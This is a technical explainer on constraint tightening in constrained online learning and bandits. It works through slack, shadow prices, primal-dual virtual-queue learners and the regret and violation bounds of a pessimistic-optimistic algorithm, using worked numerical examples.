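# Constraint tightening in online learning: using slack to reach bounded or zero violation

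## Learning under a cumulative constraint, and why learners overshoot

Online learning algorithms make a long series of decisions and use the outcomes of earlier ones to improve later ones. In many applications, each decision yields a reward but also consumes something, such as money, energy, hospital beds or tolerance for delay. The algorithm must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total consumption within a limit, and it starts without knowing how much any choice yields or consumes. Standard algorithms typically exceed the limit by a total that grows like the square root of the number of decisions. Constraint tightening is a way to remove this excess by running the algorithm with a limit slightly stricter than the real one.

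*On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (Zhou and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a cloud platform that may miss its latency target on a small fraction of jobs, say under 5%. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests an algorithm on hospital data. The algorithm assigned each incoming patient to a ward and earned a reward if the patient avoided readmission for 30 days after discharge. It had to stay within limits on ward capacity and nursing resources and meet a fairness requirement. In both cases the limit applies to a total, so a round that goes over the average the limit allows can be offset by rounds that stay under it.

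### The setting and the benchmark

In the simplest version, a bandit problem, the learner picks one action from a fixed set in each of T rounds and then observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost for that action only. Each action's mean reward and mean cost are fixed but unknown to the learner. The signed cost g of an action is its cost minus a per-round allowance, so g is positive when the cost exceeds the allowance. The learner satisfies the constraint if its signed costs average zero or less.

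It matters that the averages stay fixed. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if costs can vary arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can guarantee that both its lost reward and its overspending grow more slowly than T, even when all the functions are linear. Yu, Neely and Wei responded in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017) by studying costs drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

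Take an allowance of 0.4 per round and two actions, or arms, with these averages:

| | Reward | Cost | Signed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| Arm B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Only arm B satisfies the constraint on its own, and it earns 0.3. A learner that randomises between the arms can do better. If it plays A with probability p, its average signed cost is 0.3p − 0.2(1 − p), which reaches zero at p = 0.4, and its average reward is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) describes constrained problems with richer structure where single actions are infeasible or too cautious while a randomised policy is feasible and optimal. Zhou and Ji therefore compare their learner with the best randomised policy, which is a tougher standard than the best single action.

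Regret is the reward that the best policy satisfying the constraint would have earned over T rounds (0.5T in the example) minus the reward the learner earned. It can be negative because the learner may violate the constraint. A learner that always plays A has a regret of −0.3T but overspends by 0.3T, so regret means little unless violation is reported with it.

### Two ways to count violations

The cumulative violation is the positive part of the summed signed costs, which is the sum if it is above zero and zero otherwise. Rounds below the allowance can therefore offset rounds above it. When a problem has several constraints, Liu and colleagues take the positive part for each one separately, so saved nursing hours cannot offset an overfull ward.

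The strong violation is the sum of the positive parts of each round's excess expected cost, and nothing cancels. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out both measures for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), where the learner makes several linked decisions per episode and the limit applies to an episode's expected total cost. A bound on the strong violation is also a bound on the summed expected excess. The reverse fails, as four rounds of the two-arm problem show:

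| Round | Chance of playing A | Expected reward | Expected signed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The expected signed costs sum to zero and the expected rewards sum to 2.0, which is what the best mix earns in four rounds. Regret and cumulative violation are therefore both zero, but the strong violation is 0.4. A learner that used the 40% mix in every round would have zero for all three, because strong violation depends only on the expected cost of each round's policy, whichever arm the coin picks.

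*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that an algorithm can score zero on the weaker measures while being unsafe in every second episode, and that driving a vehicle too carefully does not undo having crashed it the time before. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) names automated anaesthesia and power-grid regulation as areas where safe periods do not offset harmful ones. The cumulative measure is the natural choice for a monthly energy budget. Other requirements fall in between, such as that of Liu and colleagues, who require the expected total to stay within the allowance at the end of every round, not only after round T. This rules out planning to exceed the allowance early and make up for it later.

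### Slack and margin

Most guarantees for these learners assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy, possibly randomised, satisfies every constraint strictly. Formally, the policy's expected signed cost is at most −δ for some δ > 0. This δ is the slack, a property of the problem. In the two-arm problem, the lowest possible average signed cost is −0.2, reached by always playing B, so the slack is 0.2.

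The condition requires that a strictly feasible policy exist, but the learner need not know one. Zhou and Ji call the assumption mild for this reason, and contrast it with algorithms for hard safety constraints, which typically need a safe action to start from. Liu and colleagues add that a safe action guarantees some slack, but slack can exist without one. Suppose there are two constraints, and one action has signed costs of −0.6 and +0.2 while another has +0.2 and −0.6. Each action breaks one constraint, but an even mix of the two averages −0.2 on both. The algorithm in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) needs much more information, because its designer must supply a strictly feasible policy, which the algorithm plays without any violation during a pre-training phase. In a middle case common in this literature, the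 learner knows δ, or a lower bound on it, but nothing about the policy that attains δ.

The margin ε is the amount by which the designer chooses to tighten the constraint, and the slack limits how large it can be. In the two-arm problem, a designer who requires an average cost of 0.35 has set ε = 0.05. Setting ε = 0.25 would require an average cost of 0.15, which is impossible because the lower-cost arm has a cost of 0.2. The margin and the slack are easy to confuse because the letters vary between papers (Yu, Neely and Wei write ε for the slack).

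### The primal-dual learner

A learner that knew all the averages could compute the 40% mix directly. A learner that doesn't know them usually moves the constraint into the objective, weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian of a policy is then its expected reward minus λ times its expected signed cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation", which rises when cost exceeds the budget and can fall once the policy is cautious.

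At a price of 0.5, arm A scores 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 and arm B scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. At a price of 2, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.7. Both arms score 0.5 at a price of 1. This price is the shadow price λ*, which is also the rate at which reward per round falls as the constraint is tightened slightly.

No fixed weight on the cost solves the problem by itself. Just below 1, the learner always plays A and exceeds the budget by 0.3 per round. Just above 1, it always plays B and gives up 0.2 of reward per round. At exactly 1, every mix has the same score, so the score does not single out the 40% mix. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that in the multi-step setting, too, maximising a fixed weighting of reward and cost is generally not equivalent to solving the constrained problem, and that the weighting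 has to change during learning.

A primal-dual learner moves it automatically. It keeps a dual variable Q, a running, non-negative tally of overspending that starts at zero (Yu, Neely and Wei call it a virtual queue), and it uses Q/V as the price. The reward weight V is a number that the designer sets; a larger V favours reward over cost. In round t the learner picks the action with the best penalised reward and then updates the tally:

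$$x_t=\arg\max_x\Big\{\hat f_t(x)-\frac{Q_t}{V}\,\hat g_t(x)\Big\},\qquad Q_{t+1}=\max\{Q_t+\hat g_t(x_t),\,0\}.$$

The hats mark current estimates of mean reward f and mean signed cost g. These estimates are often optimistic, using the highest reward and lowest cost that are plausible given the data so far, so that the learner tries actions it has little data on.

### Where the overshoot comes from

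Suppose the learner knows the averages of both arms and there is no noise. Let T be 10,000 and V be 100. Arm A has the better score as long as Q/V is below 1. Q starts at zero, so the learner plays A. Each play adds 0.3 to Q, which reaches 100 after 334 rounds. After that the learner switches back and forth and plays A in about two rounds out of five, which is the right mix. But Q has to stay near 100 to keep Q/V near 1, so the later rounds never offset the 100 units of early violation. The run ends with a cumulative violation of about 100, which is √T.

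Violating the constraint raised the learner's reward. The learner plays A about 4,200 times and earns about 5,100, against 5,000 for the best mix, so its regret is about −100. The strong violation is about 1,260, far larger than the net violation, because each play of A adds 0.3 and the plays of B offset none of it.

The general argument works the same way. Each update adds the signed cost to Q, and cutting the tally off at zero can only raise it, so the summed signed cost never exceeds the final value of Q. The violation bound in *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) follows from this fact. Slater's condition is then used to bound Q. With rewards between 0 and 1, some action always scores at least δQ/V, because the strictly feasible policy does so on average. An action that does not underspend scores at most 1, so once Q exceeds V/δ, the learner must pick an action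 that lowers Q. In the example this ceiling is 500, well above the actual value of 100. Noise complicates the proof, but Q still stays of order V/δ.

A smaller V would shrink the overshoot and would do no harm in the noiseless example. With noisy costs, however, a small V makes the price fluctuate sharply. A run of rounds with low costs by chance can also take Q down to zero, after which the tally stops recording underspending and the learner never uses the saving to earn more reward. In Zhou and Ji's proof, the dual updates add a term proportional to T/V to the regret bound, while the violation bound includes a term proportional to V. Choosing V of order √T keeps both terms at order √T. Another option is to start the tally at 100, but the right starting level is λ* times V, and λ* depends on averages that the learner has yet to estimate.

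Estimation error is the other source of overshoot. After n plays of an arm, the average of its observed costs is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The sum of 1/√n over T plays is about 2√T, or 200 for 10,000 plays. The errors add up instead of cancelling because an optimistic learner always uses an estimate near the low end of the plausible costs. It adds this low estimate to its tally, Q, but incurs the true cost, so Q understates the overshoot. Liu and colleagues avoid this source of overshoot in their main setting, where the learner sees each action's cost before choosing.

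Zhou and Ji prove that their untightened learner's regret and cumulative violation both grow like √T, multiplied by a factor that depends on how complicated the reward and cost functions are. When those functions are linear in d features, that factor grows only logarithmically with T. Yu, Neely and Wei had earlier proved √T bounds on both quantities, in expectation, for convex losses. As Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) stress in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, that violation bound also scales with 1/δ, so it gets worse as the slack shrinks. These are upper bounds, and a particular run may do better, but overshoot is familiar in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the price update to integral control, where the correction depends on accumulated error, and report that its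 overshoot and oscillations lead agents to violate constraints during training.

Constraint tightening uses the same learning algorithm but requires the average signed cost to be at most −ε instead of 0. Over T rounds, the learner aims for a total signed cost of at most −εT, so it can overshoot that target by up to εT and still satisfy the original constraint. Aiming below the original limit gives up some reward, so the margin should be large enough to absorb the overshoot but not much larger.

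## What a stricter constraint costs in reward

Suppose the designer knows the average reward and cost of every action. Choosing the best policy is then an ordinary optimisation problem, and tightening changes only the limit on the average signed cost. Every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the original one, so tightening can lower the best attainable reward but cannot raise it. A learner that runs with a margin moves toward the solution of this tightened problem, so better learning does not remove any resulting loss of reward.

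In the two-arm problem, lowering the average signed cost from 0 to −0.02 reduces arm A's share of the best mix from 40% to 36% and the reward per round from 0.5 to 0.48. For any margin ε up to 0.2, the best mix plays A with probability 0.4 − 2ε and earns 0.5 − ε per round. The loss is therefore ε per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds at ε = 0.02.

### The mixture argument

Proofs usually bound the loss without solving the tightened problem. They use two policies. One is the best policy for the original constraint, with average reward r*. The other is a strictly feasible policy, which exists by Slater's condition. Its average reward is r₀ and its average signed cost is at most −δ. Before each round, toss a biased coin and play the strictly feasible policy with probability ε/δ and the best policy with probability 1 − ε/δ. The best policy's average signed cost is at most 0, so the average signed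 cost of the mix is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\cdot(-\delta)=-\varepsilon .$$

The mix therefore satisfies the tightened constraint. Its average reward is

$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)r^*+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\,r_0=r^*-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\,(r^*-r_0).$$

The best policy for the tightened problem earns at least as much as this mix, so tightening lowers the reward by at most (ε/δ)(r* − r₀) per round. In the two-arm problem, ε/δ is 0.02/0.2, or 10%. Playing the 40% mix in nine rounds out of ten and B in the tenth gives A a share of 36%, which is the optimal share under the tightened constraint.

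Published versions of the bound often replace the reward gap r* − r₀ with its largest possible value to get a simpler formula. Liu and colleagues, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, replace the gap with 1 and get a loss of at most ε/δ per round. Zhou and Ji allow rewards between −B and B, so the gap can be as wide as 2B and their bound over T rounds is 2BTε/δ. For the two-arm problem, ε/δ gives a loss of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, five times the true loss, because the gap is only 0.2.

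The argument also covers several constraints. Liu and colleagues assume there is a single policy that stays below every limit by at least δ. Mixing it in with probability ε/δ lowers all the average costs, so the number of constraints does not appear in the bound.

The argument carries over to multi-step problems if the learner tosses the coin once, at the start of an episode, and keeps to the chosen policy until the end. The expected total cost and reward are then still weighted averages. Tossing the coin again at every step would produce a different policy, which can reach situations that neither of the original two would reach. Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use no coin and instead average the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action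 there, with later steps counting for less. Dividing each action's frequency in a state by the state's total frequency then gives a single policy with the averaged occupancy. Their setting allows the reward to be a concave function of these frequencies and the cost a convex one. The argument still holds, because the single policy's reward is at least the weighted average of the two policies' rewards and its cost is at most the weighted average of their costs.

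The argument fails when ε > δ, because 1 − ε/δ is then negative and cannot be a probability. If δ is the largest slack of any policy, no policy satisfies the tightened constraint when ε > δ. At ε = δ, the mix consists of only the strictly feasible policy.

Well before that point, a margin of ε uses up slack that the algorithm needs for other purposes, leaving only δ − ε. Ying and colleagues cap the price their algorithm can put on cost, and the cap must exceed the shadow price. For the tightened problem, they set the cap at 1 plus a reward gap divided by δ − ε, so a margin of half the slack doubles the second term. Zhou and Ji require ε ≤ δ/2, which leaves at least half the slack.

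### A lower bound from the shadow price

The mixture argument gives an upper bound on the lost reward, and the Lagrangian, or penalised reward, gives a lower bound. Under Slater's condition, the best penalised reward at the shadow price λ* equals r*. For arms A and B, both are 0.5.

Take any policy that satisfies the tightened constraint. Its signed cost is −ε or lower, so its penalised reward at λ* is at least its reward plus λ*ε. That total cannot exceed r*, so the policy earns at most r* − λ*ε. Apply the same reasoning to the strictly feasible policy, whose penalised reward is at least r₀ + λ*δ, and it follows that λ* is at most (r* − r₀)/δ. Writing v(ε) for the best average reward under a margin of ε, the two limits are

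$$\lambda^*\varepsilon\;\le\; r^*-v(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\,(r^*-r_0).$$

*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (2022) gives the bound on λ* in two forms. The first has the reward gap in the numerator, and the second has 1 instead. With several constraints, the bound applies to the sum of their shadow prices.

Efroni and colleagues apply the lower limit in the opposite direction, to policies that break the constraint. A policy that exceeds the allowance by u per round can earn at most λ*u more than r*. With arms A and B, λ* is 1, which is why the untightened learner gained about 100 in extra reward by exceeding the allowance by about 100. Tightening the constraint also reduces reward at the rate λ*, as long as the rate does not change with the margin.

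In general, the rate can rise as the margin grows but cannot fall, because v is concave. An equal mix of the best policies for two margins satisfies the margin halfway between them and earns the average of their rewards, so the best policy for the halfway margin earns at least that average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) uses this argument to show that the best value in a multi-step problem is a concave function of the constraint levels. On a graph of v against ε, the mixture bound is the straight line from r* at zero margin to r₀ at a margin of δ, and the curve lies on or above it. The shadow price gives the tangent at zero margin, and the curve lies on or below that tangent.

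If the constraint does not bind, meaning that the policy with the highest reward stays below the allowance anyway, the shadow price is zero and a small margin costs nothing. One of Liu and colleagues' own numerical tests is a case of this. It has four arms and an allowance of 0.5:

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost | Signed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
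| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Arm 4 has the highest reward and uses 0.3 less than the allowance, so a margin of up to 0.3 doesn't reduce the reward. With a larger margin, the learner can satisfy the constraint only by sometimes playing arm 1, and each further 0.01 of margin lowers the reward by 0.03. The margin in this test is 6/√t in round t, which is 0.3 or less from round 400 onwards. The low regret that Liu and colleagues report for the test is therefore little evidence of how much a margin reduces reward when the constraint binds.

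In the same example, the mixture bound depends on which strictly feasible policy is used in the mixture. With arm 1, which has the most slack, the bound is (ε/0.5) × 0.6, or 1.2ε. With arm 4, the reward gap is zero, so the bound is zero for every margin up to 0.3. Using the policy with the most slack gives a bound for the widest range of margins, but another policy may give a better bound when the margin is small.

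### Two problems with the same slack

How much a margin costs when slack is scarce depends on what happens to the reward gap. Keep arm A as it is, with a signed cost of +0.3, and let arm B's signed cost be −δ, still with a reward of 0.3. Moving one percentage point of play from A to B lowers the average reward by 0.005 and the average signed cost by 0.01 × (0.3 + δ). The shadow price is the ratio of the two:

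$$\lambda^*=\frac{0.5}{0.3+\delta}.$$

The ratio (r* − r₀)/δ is 1 at δ = 0.2 and about 1.56 at δ = 0.02, and it never rises above 1.67 however small δ becomes. It stays bounded because the best policy uses slack from B to offset A's excess over the constraint. When B leaves less slack per round, the learner can choose A less often, so r* falls towards r₀ and the gap between them shrinks with the slack.

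If we replace A with an arm C that earns 0.8 and uses exactly the allowance, C's signed cost is 0. The best policy without a margin always plays C and earns 0.8, whatever B's slack is. To meet a margin of ε, the learner has to play B with probability ε/δ, since only B has a signed cost below 0. Each play of B earns 0.5 less than C, so the loss is 0.5ε/δ per round. Here the gap r* − r₀ stays at 0.5 as the slack δ shrinks, so the loss per unit of margin, 0.5/δ, grows without limit.

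For a margin of 0.02 over 10,000 rounds, the losses are:

| | Slack 0.2 | Slack 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Arms A and B | 200 | about 312 |
| Arms C and B | 500 | 5,000 |
| General bound, εT/δ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In the right-hand column the margin equals the slack, so the learner has to play B in every round. With A and B the learner loses little reward, because the best policy without a margin earned only about 0.331 per round, but with C and B it loses five eighths of the reward.

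The general bound is twice the loss for C and B only because C earns 0.8 and B earns 0.3. If C earned 1 and B earned 0, the loss would be exactly ε/δ per round, so a designer who knows only the slack and the range of the rewards cannot get a better bound. A designer who also knows that the best policy mixes an action that uses a lot of the constraint budget with one that uses little, as with A and B, may be able to justify a much smaller bound.

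Arm C also shows why the direction in which the constraint moves matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the shadow price as the rate at which the optimal value would improve if the constraint were looser. For A and B, loosening the constraint gains reward at the same rate as tightening loses it. For C and B, loosening gains nothing because the learner already plays its best arm all the time. Tightening at δ = 0.2, however, loses 2.5 units of reward per unit of margin. Any shadow price between 0 and 2.5 makes the best penalised reward equal to 0.8, and the largest of these shadow prices measures the reward lost per unit of margin.

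### From loss per round to regret

Regret compares the learner with the best policy for the original constraint, while the learner works on the tightened problem. Liu and colleagues handle this by adding and subtracting the best tightened reward in every round. Their margin can change from round to round, so write it as ε_t:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^*-v(\varepsilon_t)\big)+\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}v(\varepsilon_t)-\text{reward earned}\Big).$$

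The bracketed difference at the end is the learner's regret on the tightened problem, which includes the effects of noise and estimation error. The sum before it does not depend on the learner. By the mixture argument, this sum is at most Σε_t/δ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so tightening adds Σε_t/δ to the regret bound, or εT/δ if the margin is constant. The bound on the sum still holds if the margin exceeds the slack in some rounds, because ε_t/δ is then above 1 and no round can lose more than 1. However, those rounds require a separate term in the analysis of the learner.

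With one constraint, Liu and colleagues set ε_t = √(6/t). These margins add up to at most 2√(6T), or about 490 over 10,000 rounds. Dividing by a slack of 0.2 gives a tightening term of about 2,450. For the first 150 rounds, the margin is at least as large as the slack. If the benchmark is B alone in those rounds, the actual loss over all 10,000 rounds would be about 460 with A and B and about 1,150 with C and B.

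The tightening term grows like √T/δ. The regret of the untightened learner already grows like √T, so a margin of this size adds regret that depends on the slack but does not change the growth rate in T. Ying and colleagues use the same property in a setting where the average reward shortfall and the average violation both shrink like T^(−1/3) over T iterations. The loss from tightening is at most proportional to the margin, so they can use a margin of order T^(−1/3) without making the shortfall shrink more slowly.

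Liu and colleagues leave open whether their regret bound depends on δ in the best possible way. The example of arms C and B shows that, for a given margin, the tightening term can be as large as a constant times ε/δ per round. It does not show that every learner, including one that uses no margin, must lose this much reward. That would require a lower bound on regret.

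## How the margin cancels the overshoot

In the noiseless run on arms A and B with T = 10,000 and V = 100, the untightened learner overspent by about 100. With a margin of 0.01, each play of A adds 0.31 to Q and each play of B subtracts 0.19. Q still climbs to about 100, the level at which both arms have the same score, and stays there, but it now includes the margins as well as the signed costs. By the last round the margins have added 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the signed costs must sum to about zero. The learner has played A about 4,000 times and B about 6,000 times, which is the best mix, and its regret has risen from −100 to 0.

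The running total is far from zero for most of this run. The learner plays A for the first 323 rounds, builds up an overshoot of about 97, and then reduces it by 0.01 per round until the end. This would violate the constraint used by Liu and colleagues, which applies at the end of every round. Their algorithm uses a margin that starts large and shrinks, and their proof must also account for noise and unknown rewards.

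### The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm

Each round begins with a context, such as a patient's age, sex and medical history, drawn from a fixed distribution independently of earlier rounds. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each pair of context and action. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights the learner does not know. Before choosing, the learner also sees the signed cost of each action in that round. A hospital often knows these costs before it assigns a patient, since the patient will take up a place in the chosen ward. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, and signed costs between −1 and 1.

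With one constraint, the learner does the following in round t:

1. It estimates the rewards optimistically. It fits the weights to the rewards it has seen and draws a confidence region around them. Each action's estimate is the highest expected reward that any weights in the region would give, cut off at 1. This is LinUCB, a standard method for bandits without constraints.
2. It scores each action by its estimated reward minus Q_t/V_t times its signed cost, and plays the action with the highest score.
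3. It adds the signed cost of that action and the margin to the tally, so that Q_{t+1} = max{Q_t + g_t + ε_t, 0}.
4. It observes the reward and updates the confidence region.

The "optimistic" part of the name refers to the reward estimates. The "pessimistic" part refers to the update of Q, which records more spending than has taken place. The learner starts with Q = 0 and uses

$$V_t=\delta\sqrt{\tfrac{2t}{3}},\qquad \varepsilon_t=\sqrt{\tfrac{6}{t}}.$$

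The designer must therefore supply δ. With K constraints, the learner keeps a separate Q for each and subtracts all the penalties from the score. V_t is then larger by a factor of K^0.25 and the margin by a factor of K^0.75.

The constraints add little computation to LinUCB, because the learner only updates one number for each. Liu and colleagues contrast this with OPLB, an earlier algorithm that has to construct a set of safe policies in every round. The learner sees the costs before it acts, so it doesn't need to estimate them, and they can depend on the context and action in any way.

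### Four rounds by hand

Suppose the learner already knows the rewards of arms A and B, there is no noise, and the designer has supplied the correct slack of 0.2. The first four rounds are:

| Round | Margin | Price Q/V | Score of A | Score of B | Plays | Q afterwards | Total signed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | A | 2.75 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 11.9 | −2.77 | 2.68 | B | 4.28 | +0.1 |
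| 3 | 1.41 | 15.1 | −3.74 | 3.33 | B | 5.50 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 16.8 | −4.25 | 3.67 | B | 6.52 | −0.3 |

The learner overspends in round 1 and has made up for it by round 3. But Q keeps rising because the margin is larger than the 0.2 that each play of B saves. The margin falls to 0.2 in round 150, when Q is about 27. Q then declines, and the learner returns to A around round 530, having underspent by about 105.

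From then on Q stays close to V_t, since the two arms have equal scores when Q equals V_t. After 10,000 rounds Q is about 16 and the margins add up to about 486. The total signed cost is Q minus the sum of the margins, or about −470. With these two arms, each unit of underspending reduces the reward by one unit, so the regret is also about 470. Margins adding up to a little over 16 would have been enough to end this run without a violation. The proof requires much larger margins because it has to cover noisy problems and problems in which Q settles much further above V_t.

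### Why the violation disappears

As in the untightened case, Q is never lower than the sum of everything added to it, which now includes the margins. Over the first τ rounds this gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} g_t\;\le\;Q_{\tau+1}-\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\varepsilon_t .$$

This holds in every run and at every round, so the expected total is within the allowance once the margins add up to more than the expected value of Q. The remaining step is to bound Q.

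Slater's condition supplies that bound by ensuring that the learner always has a way to bring Q down. The argument follows the change in ½Q², a quantity that queueing theorists call a Lyapunov function. Its expected change in one round is the drift. Squaring the update gives

$$\tfrac12 Q_{t+1}^2-\tfrac12 Q_t^2\;\le\;Q_t\,(g_t+\varepsilon_t)+1+\varepsilon_t^2 ,$$

where the last two terms cover the size of a single step, because g_t is between −1 and 1.

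Now compare the learner's choice with the strictly feasible policy, which, as before, scores at least δQ_t/V_t on average. The learner's action scores at least as much, and its estimated reward is at most 1. This means that Q_t g_t is at most V_t − δQ_t on average, and the drift is at most

$$-(\delta-\varepsilon_t)\,Q_t+V_t+1+\varepsilon_t^2 .$$

The margin ε_t leaves only δ − ε_t of the slack to reduce Q. Once the margin is at most half the slack, at least δ/2 remains. The bound on ½Q² then implies that whenever Q_t is above 4(V_t + 1 + ε_t²)/δ, it falls by at least δ/4 per round on average.

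A tendency to fall does not rule out occasional long climbs. For this, Liu and colleagues use a version of a lemma that Bruce Hajek published in 1982. If a quantity falls on average whenever it is above some threshold, and no single step is larger than a fixed size, then very high values are exponentially rare. In this case the chance that Q exceeds the threshold by x shrinks roughly like e^(−δx/16), so typical excesses are of order 1/δ. The resulting bound is

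$$\mathbb E[Q_\tau]\;\le\;\frac{4(V_\tau+1+\varepsilon_\tau^2)}{\delta}+\frac{48}{\delta}\log\frac{16}{\delta}+2+\tau_0+\sum_{t\le\tau_0}\varepsilon_t ,$$

where τ₀ = 24/δ² is the round in which the margin reaches half the slack. The last two terms allow for the rounds before that, when the drift argument does not apply and Q could in principle rise by 1 + ε_t every time.

Only the term with V_τ keeps growing. V_τ is proportional to δ, so dividing by δ cancels the slack and leaves 4√(2τ/3), or about 3.27√τ. The margins add up to about 4.90√τ. The difference is about 1.63√τ, of which the proof uses √τ. Q and the sum of the margins both grow like √τ, but the margins have the larger coefficient, so the expected total is at most a fixed number minus √τ and must eventually fall below zero.

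### What the learner gives up

The regret bound starts from the decomposition in the previous section. By the mixture argument, tightening adds at most Σε_t/δ, or about 2√6·√τ/δ, to the regret. The rest is the learner's regret on the tightened problem, which has two main causes.

One is estimation error. LinUCB overestimates the rewards of the actions it plays, and the total overestimate grows like √τ apart from logarithms.

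The other is that the learner maximises a penalised score, while the benchmark measures reward. The drift inequality bounds the resulting loss. The comparison now uses the best policy for the tightened problem instead of the strictly feasible policy. Its expected signed cost is at most −ε_t, so its contribution to the drift, Q_t times the sum of that cost and the margin, cannot be positive. Therefore V_t times the learner's shortfall in estimated reward is at most 1 + ε_t² minus the expected change in ½Q². After dividing by V_t and summing over rounds, the changes in ½Q² largely cancel, and the remainder can only lower the bound. The total shortfall is at most Σ(1 + ε_t²)/V_t, or about √6·√τ/δ plus a constant.

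The reward weight V_t is proportional to the slack δ because this choice balances two losses of reward. If the weight were v√t for some constant v, the violation proof would need margins of at least 2v/(δ√t). Tightening would then lower the reward by up to 4v√τ/δ², and maximising the penalised score would lower it by about another 2√τ/v. The sum of these losses is smallest at v = δ/√2, or about 0.71δ, which is close to the algorithm's 0.82δ. If the weight did not depend on δ, the bound on the reward lost to tightening would grow like 1/δ² instead of 1/δ.

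In the first 6/δ² rounds the margin is larger than the slack, and the tightened problem may have no solution. Liu and colleagues add at most 60/δ³ to the regret to cover these rounds. For one constraint, their theorem then gives the following bounds for every round τ up to T:

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{60}{\delta^3}+\frac{4\sqrt6\,\sqrt\tau}{\delta}+2+\sqrt{8d\tau\,\beta_\tau\log\frac{d+\tau}{d}},$$

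$$\text{violation}\le\Big(\frac{48}{\delta}\log\frac{16}{\delta}+\frac{24}{\delta^2}+\frac{30}{\delta}+8-\sqrt\tau\Big)^{+}.$$

The superscript + means the positive part, and the logarithms are natural. The confidence region gives √β_τ = m + √(2 log T + d log(1 + τ/d)), where m is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector.

### How long the guarantee takes to start

The violation bound reaches zero when √τ equals the sum of the terms that depend on δ. For one constraint:

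| Slack δ | Bound on the violation before subtracting √τ | Zero violation guaranteed after | Slack-dependent part of the regret bound at that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 38,000 rounds | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 497 | 250,000 rounds | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,810 | 3.3 million rounds | 96,000 |
| 0.1 | 5,144 | 26 million rounds | 564,000 |

A slack of 1 is the best possible case, because signed costs cannot go below −1. For small slacks, the waiting time grows like 1/δ⁴. It also rises steeply with the number of constraints. With three constraints and a slack of 1, the same formula gives about 2.3 million rounds.

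The last column leaves out the estimation term, which can be larger than everything in it. With two features and m = 1, that term is about 18,000 at round 38,000, nearly half the maximum reward the learner could have earned by then.

These waiting times are upper bounds, and the violation can disappear much sooner. In the hand calculation, where the slack was 0.2, it was gone by round 3, while the bound is 3.3 million rounds. The proof allows Q to climb at full speed for the first 24/δ² = 600 rounds, but the learner in the example played B in nearly all of them. The proof also allows Q to settle at 4V_t/δ, or 20V_t, but with arms A and B it settles at V_t. The logarithmic term, which makes up more than half of the total at a slack of 0.2, comes from random fluctuations, and the example has none. The theorem is useful for its growth rates, but a designer could not use it to predict when a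 particular system will come within its budget.

### The two experiments

Liu and colleagues ran the six-ward hospital experiment for horizons from 2,500 to 62,500 patients and reported zero violation at the end. In one representative run of 10,000 patients, the capacity violation vanished after 32 patients, the fairness violation after 50 and the nursing violation after 54.

They present this as confirmation of the theorem, but they set the reward weight V_t to 4√t and the margin to 1/√t by hand. For one constraint and the largest possible slack, the theorem requires a weight of 0.82√t and a margin of 2.45/√t. The weight in the experiment was about five times as large and the margin less than half as large, and both differences favour reward over the constraint. With more than one constraint, the theorem requires an even larger margin.

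The same settings would not work on arms A and B. Q would follow V_t and reach about 400 after 10,000 rounds, while the margins would add up to only about 200. The learner would have overspent by about 200 by the end of the run, and the overspending would keep growing. Whether hand-set values remove the violation depends on the problem, especially on how high the shadow price is relative to the margin.

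It is also unclear how much slack the hospital problem had. In the published figures, the third ward's capacity limit and fairness requirement are both 0.175. If these are the largest and smallest shares of patients the ward may receive, no policy can satisfy both strictly. Slater's condition would then fail, and the theorem could not explain the result.

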